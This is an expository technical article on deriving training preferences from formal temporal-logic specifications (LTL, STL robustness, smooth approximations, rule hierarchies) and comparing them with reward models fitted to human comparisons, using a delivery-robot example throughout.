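# Preference signals from formal specifications: what they guarantee, compared with learned reward models

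## Rules, trajectories and two ways to make a training signal

Preference signals from formal specifications are a way of training robots and other AI systems. Much of today's training relies on judgements that one behaviour is better than another, and people usually make these comparisons. A computer program can make them instead if someone first writes the rule the behaviour should follow, in a logical language exact enough to calculate whether a recorded behaviour follows it. The written rule is called a specification, and the program that evaluates it is called a formal checker. The checker's advantage is that its calculation is easy to repeat and gives the same answer every time. It is less clear how much this helps, because several steps separate a correct verdict on a recording from a trained system that follows the rule.

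### Policies, trajectories and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step, the system observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and moves to a new state that depends partly on chance. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, now usually a neural network. A trajectory is the recorded sequence of states and actions from one run. In the textbook setting, the Markov decision process, the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, and the learner does not know these probabilities in advance. One policy can therefore produce many different trajectories, so a claim about a policy is about the distribution of trajectories it produces.

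A reward is a number attached to each step. The learner adjusts its policy π to make the expected total as large as possible, often after shrinking later rewards by a factor γ below 1 for every step of delay:

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Choosing the numbers for a reward function is hard. In *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a warehouse robot that should move boxes without hitting anything. Its designer must decide when rewards arrive, how a collision weighs against a successful move, and how much credit partial progress earns. The paper argues that reward design mixes two separate jobs, stating the task and giving the learner enough hints to master it. Some tasks cannot be expressed as a reward that depends only on the current state and action. If a robot must drive to a place and then return through the same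 corridor, such a reward cannot distinguish the outward leg from the return, though a specification can state the task in one line.

Jothimurugan and colleagues treat a specification as a function that assigns 1 to trajectories that obey the rule and 0 to those that do not. The average of this function over a policy's trajectories is the policy's satisfaction probability. Suppose the rule is "eventually reach the goal". One action leads to the goal half the time and to a dead end otherwise. Another leads to a waiting state, where the system has a small chance of moving to the goal at each step. The satisfaction probability is 0.5 for a policy that takes the first action and 1 for a policy that takes the second, however long the wait.

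### Rules about time

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which the computer scientist Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for checking programs, is a language for rules about the order of events. It starts from statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the robot is in the storage room". A labelling function lists, for every state of the system, which of these statements hold there, and the truth of a formula depends on the trajectory only through these labels. Formulas combine the statements with the ordinary "not", "and", "or" and "implies", and with operators for time. Three of them do most of the work:

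- Always φ, in symbols □φ: φ holds now and at every later moment.
- Eventually φ, in symbols ◇φ: φ holds now or at some later moment.
- φ until ψ, in symbols φ U ψ: ψ holds at some moment, and φ holds at every moment before it.

The operators nest. Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, give the example of an office robot that must keep returning to two offices, stay out of the conference room while people are using it, and visit the break room at least once:

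□◇O₁ ∧ □◇O₂ ∧ □(C_busy ⇒ ¬C) ∧ ◇B

On an infinite trajectory, □◇O₁ means that at every moment a visit to office 1 still lies ahead, so the robot visits it infinitely many times. Recordings are finite, so work on recorded behaviour often uses a variant for finite sequences from De Giacomo and Vardi (2013), which *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026) sets out. The variant uses the same operators, but their meaning can change. On a finite trajectory, □◇O₁ holds exactly when the robot is in office 1 at the last step, which is a much weaker requirement and probably not what the person who wrote the formula intended.

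Many rules for machines concern measured quantities and deadlines, and LTL has neither. *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* (Maler and Nickovic, 2004) introduced signal temporal logic (STL) to cover them. STL predicates compare a measurement with a threshold, as in "distance to the nearest person is at least 1 metre". The temporal operators carry a time window [a, b], counted from the moment t at which the formula applies. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) defines when a trajectory satisfies a formula. A trajectory satisfies □[a,b] φ at time t if φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b, and ◇[a,b] φ if φ holds at least once in that window. It satisfies φ U[a,b] ψ if ψ holds at some moment in the window and φ holds from t until then. A trajectory satisfies the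 formula as a whole if it satisfies it at time 0.

An example from circuit testing, which Maler and Ničković use in a later paper, shows how much a short formula can hold. A signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, x must within 600 time units drop below 1 in absolute value and stay there for at least 300:

□(|x| < 6) ∧ □(trigger rises ⇒ ◇[0,600] □[0,300] |x| < 1)

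A checker evaluates such a formula from the inside out. It computes whether each predicate is true at each moment, then computes the truth of each operator from the values of its operands, until it has a single true or false value for the whole formula. STL also defines a numerical value, called robustness, which measures the margin by which a trajectory satisfies or violates the formula.

### A delivery robot

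One small example will serve throughout. A delivery robot must always stay at least 1 metre from people, and it must come within 0.5 metres of a dock within 10 seconds. In STL:

□(distance to nearest person ≥ 1) ∧ ◇[0,10] (distance to dock ≤ 0.5)

Here are five trajectories, each summarized by the robot's closest distance to any person over the whole trajectory and its closest distance to the dock during the first 10 seconds.

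| Trajectory | Closest to a person (m) | Closest to the dock (m) | Keeps its distance | Reaches the dock in time | Satisfies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 0.2 | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 1.1 | 0.0 | yes | yes | yes |
| C | 0.9 | 0.0 | no | yes | no |
| D | 0.2 | 0.0 | no | yes | no |
| E | 5.0 | 4.0 | yes | no | no |

Two numbers are enough to check the rule because "always at least 1 metre" is true exactly when the smallest distance to a person is at least 1 metre, and "at some moment within 0.5 metres" is true exactly when the smallest distance to the dock is at most 0.5 metres. C misses the rule by 10 centimetres and D by 80, while E stays away from people but never reaches the dock. The rule is false for all three.

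### People and checkers as sources of preference pairs

A preference pair consists of two behaviours and a label that marks the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) used such labels from ordinary people to train systems to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task and watched two video clips, each one to two seconds long. They picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them, in which case the pair was dropped. An answer took three to five seconds on average. The researchers trained most of the behaviours they tried with between 30 minutes and five hours of this work per task, covering less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment. About an hour was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip, for which they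 saw no obvious way to write a reward by hand.

The short clips are better suited to judging a backflip than a delivery, because nobody can tell from a two-second clip whether a robot reaches its dock within ten seconds. People also judge by what they like, which may break a rule. Karagulle and colleagues point out that drivers sometimes prefer to roll slowly through a stop sign, which is illegal.

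A formal checker labels a pair by evaluating both behaviours against the specification. If one satisfies the rule and the other violates it, the label follows at once. For the delivery robot this settles six of the ten possible pairs, since A and B each rank above C, D and E. It leaves four open, A against B and the three pairs among the violators. To rank those, a designer has to add something to the verdict. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, do this for tasks with ordered subgoals, such as gathering wood, then stone, then iron to make a sword in a small grid world. They turn the specification into a finite automaton, a machine with a handful of states that tracks how far the task has progressed, and compute for each trajectory

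score = w_s · (subgoals completed in order) − w_d · (distance to the next subgoal)

with w_s much larger than w_d. The score serves only to order the two trajectories, and its size never enters the reward. Even so, the distance term is a choice by the designer. It makes good sense as a hint to the learner, but the rule itself does not say that a failed attempt ending three squares from the iron beats one ending five squares away.

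Checkers can also evaluate a model of the system instead of a recording. *Fine-Tuning Language Models Using Formal Methods Feedback* (2023) used the language model Llama 2 to write driving controllers for tasks such as turning right at a traffic light. It checked each controller against an automaton that described the traffic scenario and used the verdicts as preferences for further training. This kind of check covers every sequence of events that the traffic model allows, while a recording covers only one, but the verdicts can be wrong if the traffic model is inaccurate.

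Cost is the plainest difference between the two sources. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveyed about 150 methods for judging robot behaviour and found that human verdicts are expensive and sparse, while rule-based ones are cheap and repeatable once the necessary state information is available. Setup adds to the cost of rule-based verdicts, because someone must write the formula, which takes expertise in temporal logic and knowledge of the task, and connect it to the robot's data.

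### From pairs to a trained policy

Whoever supplies the labels, the usual next step is to fit a reward model, a function that scores behaviour for use in training. The link between scores and choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Let R(τ) be the sum of the model's rewards over the steps of a trajectory τ. The probability that the judge prefers τ₁ to τ₂ is then

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = exp R(τ₁) / (exp R(τ₁) + exp R(τ₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(τ₁) − R(τ₂))))

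Equal totals give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who wins. Fitting R means choosing the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising the sum of −log P(preferred ≻ other) over all pairs. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for a 10% chance that a person answers at random, so the predicted probability never exceeds 95%, however large the lead.

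The formula assumes a total order, meaning that any two behaviours can be compared on a single scale, as *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) points out. It also depends only on the differences between totals. Adding 100 to every total leaves each predicted choice unchanged, so comparisons cannot fix a zero point. A specification has a definite line between obeying and violating, but a reward model fitted to comparisons does not, so a reward of +2 does not show whether the robot kept its distance.

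*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method for training language models on preferences without a separate reward model. The method expresses the reward as the logarithm of the ratio between the probability the policy gives an answer and the probability a fixed reference model gives it. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to the preference pairs therefore trains the policy directly.

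### Five claims behind one word

The word "guarantee" turns up all over this literature, and it can stand for any of five claims:

1. The labels are right: the order that the checker assigns to a pair follows from the formula.
2. A scorer fitted to those labels keeps the order on new trajectories.
3. The best policy for the training signal satisfies the rule as often as any policy can.
4. The policy that training actually produces satisfies the rule, always or with a stated probability.
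5. The formula says what people meant.

A logical specification gives a correct verdict on a recorded trajectory if the program that evaluates it and the inputs are both correct. Correct inputs are harder to guarantee. *SPECOLA* (2026), a paper on a tool for testing robots, notes that an evaluator must connect every predicate to the state of the simulator. Outside a simulator, that state isn't available, so quantities such as the distance to the nearest person have to be estimated from sensors.

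The second claim is about generalisation. A scorer offers a ranking guarantee if it places every satisfying trajectory above every violating one, including those outside its training data. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to a finite set of pairs does not ensure this. A theorem by Alinejad and colleagues concludes that the trained policy is close to optimal for the true objective, but it assumes something close to the first two claims. Its premises include that the checker's preferences agree with the true objective by a fixed margin, and that the learned reward matches that objective to within a small error on most trajectories from the distribution that supplied the pairs. In the simpler version of their method, the pairs come from random behaviour, which differs from the behaviour of a trained policy.

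The third claim, the optimality guarantee, depends on how the signal rewards success. For rules that can be settled in a fixed number of steps, Jothimurugan and colleagues achieve it by giving a reward of 1 at the end if the trajectory satisfies the rule and 0 if it does not. The policy with the highest expected reward then also has the highest probability of satisfying the rule. This may not hold when the reward depends on the margin of success. In *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning*, Krsmanović and Finkbeiner (2026) use a reward that grows with the robustness, and they note that in an environment with chance events, a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin but occasionally violates the rule can score higher than one that always succeeds narrowly.

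The fourth claim, the policy guarantee, can fail even with an optimality guarantee. If somebody steps out of a doorway 60 centimetres in front of the delivery robot, no policy can stay a metre away, so the highest possible satisfaction probability is below 1. Training may also stop well short of the best policy. A reward given only on success gives an untrained policy almost nothing to learn from, and the theorem in *RLAF* requires the learner to try every action in every state infinitely often, which no real training run does.

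The fifth claim lies outside the mathematics. Wan and colleagues write that formal verdicts carry strong guarantees only when the criteria, the state estimates and the assumptions about the physics represent the task accurately. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) likewise lists obtaining the specification as a source of error. The delivery rule has this problem. It requires the robot to come within half a metre of the dock at some moment in the first ten seconds, but not to stay there. A robot that comes that close at second nine and then drives off with the parcel still on board satisfies the formula. Writing ◇[0,10] □[0,60] in front of the dock condition, as in the circuit example, would close the gap, but somebody would have to notice it first. A person comparing two videos of the deliveries would probably do so straight away.

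## How a formula scores a trajectory

Robustness can rank the four delivery-robot pairs that a true-or-false verdict cannot rank. It replaces each true-or-false step of the checker's calculation with arithmetic on margins, so the checker returns a number. Donzé and Maler published the standard definition in 2010.

### From margins to a score

Write each predicate in the form f(s) ≥ 0, where s is the state. "Distance to the nearest person is at least 1 metre" becomes distance − 1 ≥ 0, and the left-hand side is the margin. Let ρ(φ, t) stand for the robustness of formula φ at time t on a given trajectory. Then:

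- Predicate: ρ(f ≥ 0, t) = f(s(t))
- Not: ρ(¬φ, t) = −ρ(φ, t)
- And: ρ(φ ∧ ψ, t) = min(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- Or: ρ(φ ∨ ψ, t) = max(ρ(φ, t), ρ(ψ, t))
- Always: ρ(□[a,b] φ, t) = the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) over all t′ from t + a to t + b
- Eventually: ρ(◇[a,b] φ, t) = the maximum of ρ(φ, t′) over the same window
- Until: ρ(φ U[a,b] ψ, t) = the maximum, over all t′ in the same window, of min(ρ(ψ, t′), the smallest ρ(φ, t″) for t″ from t up to but not including t′)

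The trajectory's score is the formula's value at time 0. "Always" takes the minimum over the window because it is an "and" over every moment, and "eventually" takes the maximum because it is an "or" over the same moments.

"Until" nests a minimum inside a maximum. Suppose a robot must stay below 1 metre per second until it has passed a doorway. Four readings give speed margins of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and doorway margins of −2, −1, 0.2 and 0.9. The checker treats each reading in turn as the moment of passing, and takes the smallest of the doorway margin at that reading and the speed margins before it. The results are −2, −1, 0.2 and 0.1, where the last is the smallest of 0.9, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The score is the largest result, 0.2. The robot breaks the speed limit at the last reading, but it has already passed the doorway by then, so this does not lower the score.

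The calculation takes little compute. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose running time grows in proportion to the number of readings times the size of the formula.

### Why the sign is reliable, except at zero

Robustness is sound, meaning that a positive score implies that the trajectory satisfies the formula and a negative score implies that the trajectory violates it. The proof is by induction on the structure of the formula. For a predicate f(s) ≥ 0, the claim is immediate, since f(s) > 0 makes the predicate true and f(s) < 0 makes it false. The inductive step assumes the claim for φ and ψ.

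- If ¬φ has a positive score, φ has a negative one, so φ is false and ¬φ is true. The same argument works with the signs exchanged.
- If the minimum of two scores is positive, both are positive, so both formulas are true. If it is negative, at least one formula is false, and so is the "and".
- If the maximum is positive, at least one formula is true. If it is negative, both are false.

"Always", "eventually" and "until" are minima and maxima over moments, so they need no new argument. Chevallier and colleagues wrote such a proof in Isabelle, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, and then generated their evaluator's code automatically from the verified definitions. This removes one source of error in a checker, programming mistakes made when turning the definitions into software.

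A score of zero does not show whether a trajectory satisfies the formula. If the robot's closest distance to a person is exactly 1 metre, "at least 1 metre" is true and scores 0. Its negation is false and scores −0, which is also 0. *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) therefore labels zero "inconclusive". An exact zero is rare for measured distances, but for some common rules, discussed at the end of this section, zero is the best possible score.

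### The five deliveries

The delivery rule joins an "always" condition and an "eventually" condition with "and", so its score is the smaller of two margins. The first is the closest distance to a person minus 1. The second is 0.5 minus the closest distance to the dock within 10 seconds.

| Trajectory | Margin to people (m) | Margin at the dock (m) | Score | Satisfies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
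| A | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | yes |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | yes |
| C | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.1 | no |
| D | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.8 | no |
| E | 4.0 | −3.5 | −3.5 | no |

The runs that satisfy the formula come first, as soundness requires, but the order below them is hard to defend. D ranks far above E, even though D came within 20 centimetres of a person and E harmlessly stayed away from everyone.

This is because the size of the score measures how much the signal can change without changing whether the run satisfies the rule. *Temporal Logic Resilience for Continuous-time Systems* (2026) proves that robustness is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the score changes by at most a constant multiple of the change in the signal. Here that constant is one, so run A still satisfies the rule if every recorded distance is off by less than 30 centimetres, and no change smaller than 3.5 metres could make E satisfy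 it. This is useful when sensors are noisy. But E's score is so low because the dock was far away, which has nothing to do with danger.

The order also depends on units. If the designer records distances to people in centimetres but leaves distances to the dock in metres, the rule keeps its meaning and every run keeps its verdict. However, the scores become 0.3 for A, 0.5 for B, −10 for C, −80 for D and −3.5 for E. E now scores highest among the violating runs, and A and B have swapped places.

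*Logic of Fuzzy Paths* (Grover, Gupta and Křetínský, 2026) gives a starker example, a rule that a robot must stay 2,000 millimetres from a wall and that the temperature must be at least 18 degrees. A score of −20 can mean that the robot is 2 centimetres too close to the wall or that the room is at −2 degrees. Rescaling the predicates helps, but the paper points out that this takes knowledge of the domain. *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2019) divides each quantity by its range, which makes a battery percentage comparable with a position. This would help little with the delivery robot, because both quantities are distances in the same building. Their ranges would be about equal, so D would still score above E.

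Even with well-chosen units, scoring remains difficult because harm may not increase linearly with the size of a deviation. Grover and colleagues describe a robot passing through a narrow gap with 50 centimetres to spare. Drifting 10 centimetres is fine, but drifting 40 nearly causes a collision, though it would be normal in a wide corridor. To rank D below E for the right reason, someone has to specify that keeping away from people matters more than arriving, for instance through a priority order or positive weights on the formula's parts.

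### What the minimum and maximum hide

Each score comes from one predicate at one moment. A sixth run, F, comes within 20 centimetres of a person and gets no closer to the dock than 4 metres. Its margins are −0.8 and −3.5, so it scores −3.5, the same as the harmless E. The near-collision doesn't affect the score because the other shortfall is larger. Duration doesn't affect it either, so a robot that brushes past somebody once at 20 centimetres scores the same as one that follows somebody at that distance down the whole corridor.

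Scoring a trajectory by the minimum over several conditions can hide progress from a learner that improves by trying small changes. If five conditions all score 1, improving up to four of them leaves the minimum at 1, so the learner sees no sign that it is on the right track. Varnai and Dimarogonas (2020) call this shadowing in *On Robustness Metrics for Learning STL Tasks*.

A related problem appears when the reward at each step is the change in the score so far. After a robot has come within 20 centimetres of somebody, nothing it does later can raise the minimum, so backing away earns no reward. Krsmanović and Finkbeiner, who use this kind of reward, add a penalty at every step proportional to the current violation, and a term that rewards progress on every parallel subtask, including those that do not currently determine the score.

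### Smooth approximations

Minima and maxima also have kinks, where the slope jumps, and this hampers optimisers that follow slopes. The usual substitute for the maximum of m numbers is the log-sum-exp function:

max(a₁, …, a_m) ≈ (1/k) · log(exp(k·a₁) + … + exp(k·a_m))

A mirror-image formula approximates the minimum. A larger k gives a closer fit and sharper corners. A smooth score lets an optimiser adjust a whole path at once. Chevallier and colleagues used such a score in a simulated sickroom, where a robot had to fetch medicine from a cabinet, bring it to the bedside and return to its dock within 50 seconds without hitting the furniture. They started from straight lines that ran through obstacles, and 500 rounds of adjustment produced a path that met the specification.

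A score smoothed with log-sum-exp is not sound, meaning that a trajectory can score above zero and still violate the formula. Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin (2020), in *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control*, attribute this to log-sum-exp overestimating the maximum. The error can be as large as log(m)/k, where m is the number of values being compared and k controls how closely log-sum-exp approximates the maximum.

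The delivery rule shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a robot stands still 0.6 metres from the dock for the full 10 seconds, with nobody within 5 metres. It is 10 centimetres too far away, so its true score is −0.1. With one reading per second from second 0 to second 10, the "eventually" covers eleven margins of −0.1. For k = 10 the smooth maximum is

(1/10) · log(11 · exp(−1)) = −0.1 + 0.24 = 0.14

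Adding the other half of the rule with "and" hardly changes the score, because the margin to people is at least 4 metres. A run that violates the rule therefore gets a positive score, higher than B's, although B satisfies the rule with a true score of 0.1. More frequent readings increase the error, and ten per second would give a score of 0.36. Here k has to exceed about 24 for the score to have the correct sign.

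One way to handle this error is to require a smooth score above the largest possible error instead of above zero. Another is to raise k during training, which *STLCG++* (2025) describes as common practice in deep learning. The theorem in *GradSTL* covers only the limit in which the smoothing disappears, so it guarantees nothing for any fixed amount of smoothing.

A third approach uses approximations that never exceed the exact values. Gilpin and colleagues keep log-sum-exp for the minimum, which it underestimates, and replace the maximum with an average that gives larger numbers more weight. An average cannot exceed its largest number, so a positive score implies that the trajectory satisfies the formula. *Sound Compilation of Weighted Event Signal Temporal Logic to Timeless Geometric Control* (2026) gets the same effect for an "or" of two conditions by subtracting the largest possible error,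 log(2)/k, from the smooth maximum.

This is enough for planning a path, which only requires positive scores to be reliable, but not for ranking, because a run that satisfies the rule can now have a negative score. A robot that is 1.5 metres from the dock at ten readings and 0.4 metres away at one satisfies the rule, with a true score of 0.1. With k = 1, Gilpin and colleagues' maximum gives it −0.75, so it ranks below the robot that stood still just out of reach, which violates the rule but keeps its score of −0.1. With k = 10, the satisfying run's score returns to 0.1, but the method doesn't guarantee that a given k is large enough for every pair.

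A checker that only labels pairs can avoid this problem because it needs no gradients and can use the exact minimum and maximum. *ScanSTL* (2026), a tool for fast evaluation of STL formulas, keeps its exact evaluator separate from its smooth functions, which is probably the right design for preference labels too.

### Averages and delays

Mehdipour and colleagues attack the hiding itself. Their arithmetic-geometric mean robustness first rescales every signal to lie between −1 and 1. For an "and" whose parts all have positive scores η₁, …, η_m, the result is

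((1 + η₁) · … · (1 + η_m))^(1/m) − 1

If any part scores zero or below, the result is the average of all the scores, with positive scores counted as 0. "Always" applies the same rule across moments, and "or" and "eventually" use the rule with positive and negative swapped. If two conditions joined by "and" both score 0.2, their combined score is 0.2. If one of them rises to 1, the combined score rises to 0.55, whereas the minimum would stay at 0.2.

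This score remains sound in both directions because the way it combines the parts depends on whether any part has failed. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) proves the same for signals in continuous time, and *Quantitative temporal logic for safe and robust planning, learning, and control* (Ahmad, 2026) proves it for a second temporal logic built around time windows. In one of Ahmad's tests, a simulated wheeled robot had to visit two regions and avoid an obstacle. A planner guided by the minimum and maximum failed to find a path that met these requirements, while two guided by averages succeeded.

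Averaging also changes which trajectories score higher. Under "eventually", a robot scores higher the longer it stays at the dock, though the rule requires it to be there for only a single moment. Rewarding the extra time can be useful. Mehdipour and colleagues planned paths through two regions, once with a log-sum-exp score and once with averages, and then added random noise to the controls. The log-sum-exp plan broke the rule in 58% of simulations, while the averaging plan broke it in 41% because it spent more time inside each region.

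When trajectories violate the formula, averaging can rank a dangerous one above a milder one. Under the rule "always keep 1 metre away", a robot that comes within 20 centimetres of somebody at one reading in ten has an average of −0.08 before rescaling, while a robot that stays 90 centimetres away throughout has −0.1. The near-collision ranks higher because its one large violation is averaged with nine readings that have none.

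Other measures use time instead of distance. *Synthesis of Temporally-Robust Policies for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks using Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines time robustness as the furthest a trajectory can be shifted in time before its verdict changes. A robot that reaches the dock at second 3 and waits there could run 7 seconds late and still satisfy the formula, while one that arrives at second 9 could run only 1 second late, though both may have the same score in metres. *Time-Robust Path Planning with Piece-Wise Linear Trajectory for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024) proves, by the same kind of induction as above, that a positive value again implies satisfaction.

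The original version of temporal robustness allows time shifts in only one direction, so it does not cover a case where one event comes early and another late. *Combined Left and Right Temporal Robustness for Control under STL Specifications* (2023) introduces a sound measure that covers this case. Measuring every predicate in seconds removes the conflict between units, but a second spent too close to a person still counts the same as a second's delay at the dock.

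### Six properties that pull against each other

Varnai and Dimarogonas asked what a good replacement for the minimum would look like if the purpose is to help a learner. They list six properties for the operation that combines the scores of an "and":

- It is sound.
- Combining equal scores returns that score (idempotence), and the order of the scores does not matter.
- It is smooth, except possibly where two scores tie for the lowest.
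- Starting from equal scores other than zero, raising any one of them raises the result. This is the cure for shadowing.
- The result lies between the lowest and the highest score.
- Multiplying all scores by the same positive number multiplies the result by it.

The minimum lacks the third and fourth. The arithmetic-geometric mean lacks the third and the last.

The exception for ties is unavoidable, because no operation can be sound, idempotent and smooth everywhere. Suppose an operation combines two scores, x and y. When y is positive, soundness means the result changes sign with x, so by continuity it is 0 when x is 0. The same holds with x and y exchanged. The result therefore has zero slope in both x and y at the point where both are 0. If the operation were smooth there, raising both scores to a tiny ε would leave the result at 0, to a first approximation, but an idempotent operation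 must return ε.

They then construct an operation with all six properties. When the lowest score m is negative, it computes rᵢ = (ρᵢ − m)/m for each score ρᵢ, and combines them as

Σ m · exp(rᵢ) · exp(ν·rᵢ) / Σ exp(ν·rᵢ)

where a larger ν brings the result closer to the ordinary minimum. They also prove that any operation with all six properties must sometimes fall when one of its inputs rises.

As a result, the formula can rank a worse run of the delivery robot above a better one. Applied to the "and" between the two halves of the rule, with their setting ν = 3, it gives run E, with margins of 4.0 and −3.5, a score of −3.50. It gives run F, with margins of −0.8 and −3.5, a score of −3.33. Run F ranks higher even though the robot nearly hit somebody and also missed the dock, while in run E it only missed the dock. Both scores are negative, so the formula is still sound, but soundness does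 not prevent this ranking.

The new measure did fairly well as a training aid. In simulation, a robot had to keep visiting two nearby regions, and the researchers ran the learner 25 times for each measure at each of three levels of guidance from a hand-designed controller. With the new measure, the learner satisfied the specification 20 to 25% sooner than with the minimum. With weak or strong guidance, it found a feasible solution in every run using either measure. Without guidance, it succeeded in 84% of runs with the minimum, 60% with the new measure and 48% with the arithmetic-geometric mean. These results come from one small task, so they do not settle which measure is best. *STL-Based Synthesis of Feedback Controllers Using Reinforcement Learning* (Singh and Saha, 2023) proposes another set of scoring rules for generating rewards and reports that it outperformed existing ones on several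 continuous control benchmarks.

### Conditions that can never score above zero

Traffic rules often require a full stop, but "speed equals zero" is awkward for any margin-based measure. STL expresses v = 0 as v ≥ 0 ∧ −v ≥ 0, which has robustness min(v, −v), or −|v|. A car rolling at 2 metres per second scores −2, while a car that stops completely scores 0, the only score that doesn't determine whether the formula is satisfied.

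The zero then carries through to the score of the whole formula. Karagulle and colleagues use a rule that a car must eventually stop at the right place and stay there. Every car that fully complies scores 0, whether it stops neatly or awkwardly, so the score cannot rank these cars. Weighting parts of the formula does not help, since any multiple of zero is zero.

Their repair adds a signal b to the recording and uses it in place of the equality in the formula. The checker sets b to +∞ when the speed is zero and to −∞ otherwise. When the car is standing still, the infinite margin doesn't affect the minimum, so the other conditions, such as how far from the line the car stopped, determine the score. When the car fails to stop, the score is −∞. The clause v ≥ 0, which requires that the car never reverse, needs similar treatment because its margin is also zero while the car stands still. The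 same method handles facts that are either true or false, such as whether a pedestrian is present.

The repair gives every violator the same score, whether the car creeps past the sign at walking pace or races through it. It also requires a recorded speed of exactly zero, which a real sensor may never report. A designer could instead allow a tolerance by writing |v| ≤ 0.05. Scores could then be positive but never above 0.05, and because the formula takes a minimum, any other margin larger than that would not affect the score. Keeping the infinite values and using the tolerance only to decide when b switches avoids this problem, but the designer still has to choose the tolerance.

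## Ranking trajectories when several rules conflict

Self-driving cars often need priorities among rules, like the one that would rank the delivery robot's run E above its run D. If a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane, the car behind it may have to cross a line or stop in traffic, and either choice breaks a rule. When no trajectory satisfies every rule, the ranking has to depend on which violation is worse.

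Designers can count the rules that each trajectory satisfies, rank the rules by priority, or use a partial order, which leaves some pairs of trajectories unranked. All three methods rank trajectories that satisfy every rule above those that break at least one, so they differ only in how they order the trajectories that break rules.

### Counting and priorities

Suppose the delivery robot has a third rule, to stay in its marked lane, and the designer lists the rules from most to least important: keep 1 metre from people, reach the dock in time, stay in the lane. Run D stayed in the lane, while run E left it to avoid everyone.

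| Run | Keeps its distance (weight 4) | Reaches the dock (weight 2) | Stays in lane (weight 1) | Rules satisfied | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | no | yes | yes | 2 | 3 |
| E | yes | no | no | 1 | 4 |

Counting ranks D, the near-collision, higher. The experiment that trained Llama 2 to write driving controllers used this method. The ranking also depends on how the designer divides up the rules. Splitting "reach the dock" into "leave the stockroom" and "arrive at the dock", for example, makes delivery count twice.

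The weights 4, 2 and 1 prefer E. Each weight exceeds the sum of those below it, so lesser rules can never outvote a more important one. Veer, Leung and colleagues (2022), in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles*, extend this to N rules:

rank = 2^N − Σ 2^(N−i) · step(ρᵢ)

Here ρᵢ is the robustness of rule i, and step(ρᵢ) is 1 if ρᵢ is at least zero and 0 otherwise. Rank 1 is best. Three rules give eight ranks, and E is fourth and D is fifth.

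### A reward that keeps the priorities

Two trajectories that satisfy the same rules have the same rank. To separate them, Veer and colleagues add robustness as a tie-breaker:

R = Σ (a^(N−i+1) · step(ρᵢ) + ρᵢ/N)

where a is greater than 2 and every ρᵢ lies between −a/2 and a/2. The ρᵢ/N terms add up to the average robustness.

Because ρᵢ is bounded, this average cannot overturn a priority. Suppose two trajectories have different ranks, and let k be the most important rule that only one of them satisfies. The higher-ranked trajectory satisfies rule k and receives a^(N−k+1) for it. The other can receive at most a^(N−k) + … + a from the less important rules, which is smaller by at least a. Each trajectory's average robustness lies between −a/2 and a/2, so the lower-ranked trajectory's average can exceed the other's by at most a. The excess is in fact always less than a, because the higher-ranked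 trajectory's robustness on rule k is not negative. The higher-ranked trajectory therefore always has the larger reward.

With a = 2.01, the value used in the paper's experiments, the three weights are 8.12, 4.04 and 2.01. E earns 8.12 for the rules it satisfies and D earns 6.05. If the reward used raw distances and E had ended 30 metres short of the dock zone, E would lose 10 points and rank below D. Veer and colleagues prevent this by replacing each robustness value ρ with tanh(ρ/s), which lies between −1 and 1 and has the same sign as ρ.

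For gradient-based planning, the paper also replaces the step function with a sigmoid, a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1. The theorem does not cover this version. At the sharpness used in the paper's illustration, a trajectory that satisfies the top rule by a scaled margin of 0.01 gets 57% of that rule's weight, and one that misses by 0.01 gets 43%. If the second trajectory clearly satisfies the two lower rules and the first clearly breaks both, the second gets the higher reward despite breaking the top rule.

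Veer and colleagues tested the smooth reward in a driving simulator. Their six rules for ordinary roads, from highest to lowest priority, were to avoid collisions, not cross a solid line, not cross a dashed line, line up with the lane, drive at 2 metres per second or more, and drive at 15 metres per second or less. The planner scored 7,776 candidate trajectories, picked the best and refined it in up to ten gradient steps.

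With a stationary car ahead and no time to stop, the simulated car moved into the left lane, which broke the dashed-line rule. When another car blocked that lane, the simulated car passed on the shoulder and broke the solid-line rule instead. At a lower speed, it stopped and broke only the minimum-speed rule. It also passed a double-parked car without breaking any rule. Two further scenarios added a stop sign at an intersection. The simulated car stopped for a second in both, then let a nearby car cross first in one scenario and crossed before a distant car in the other.

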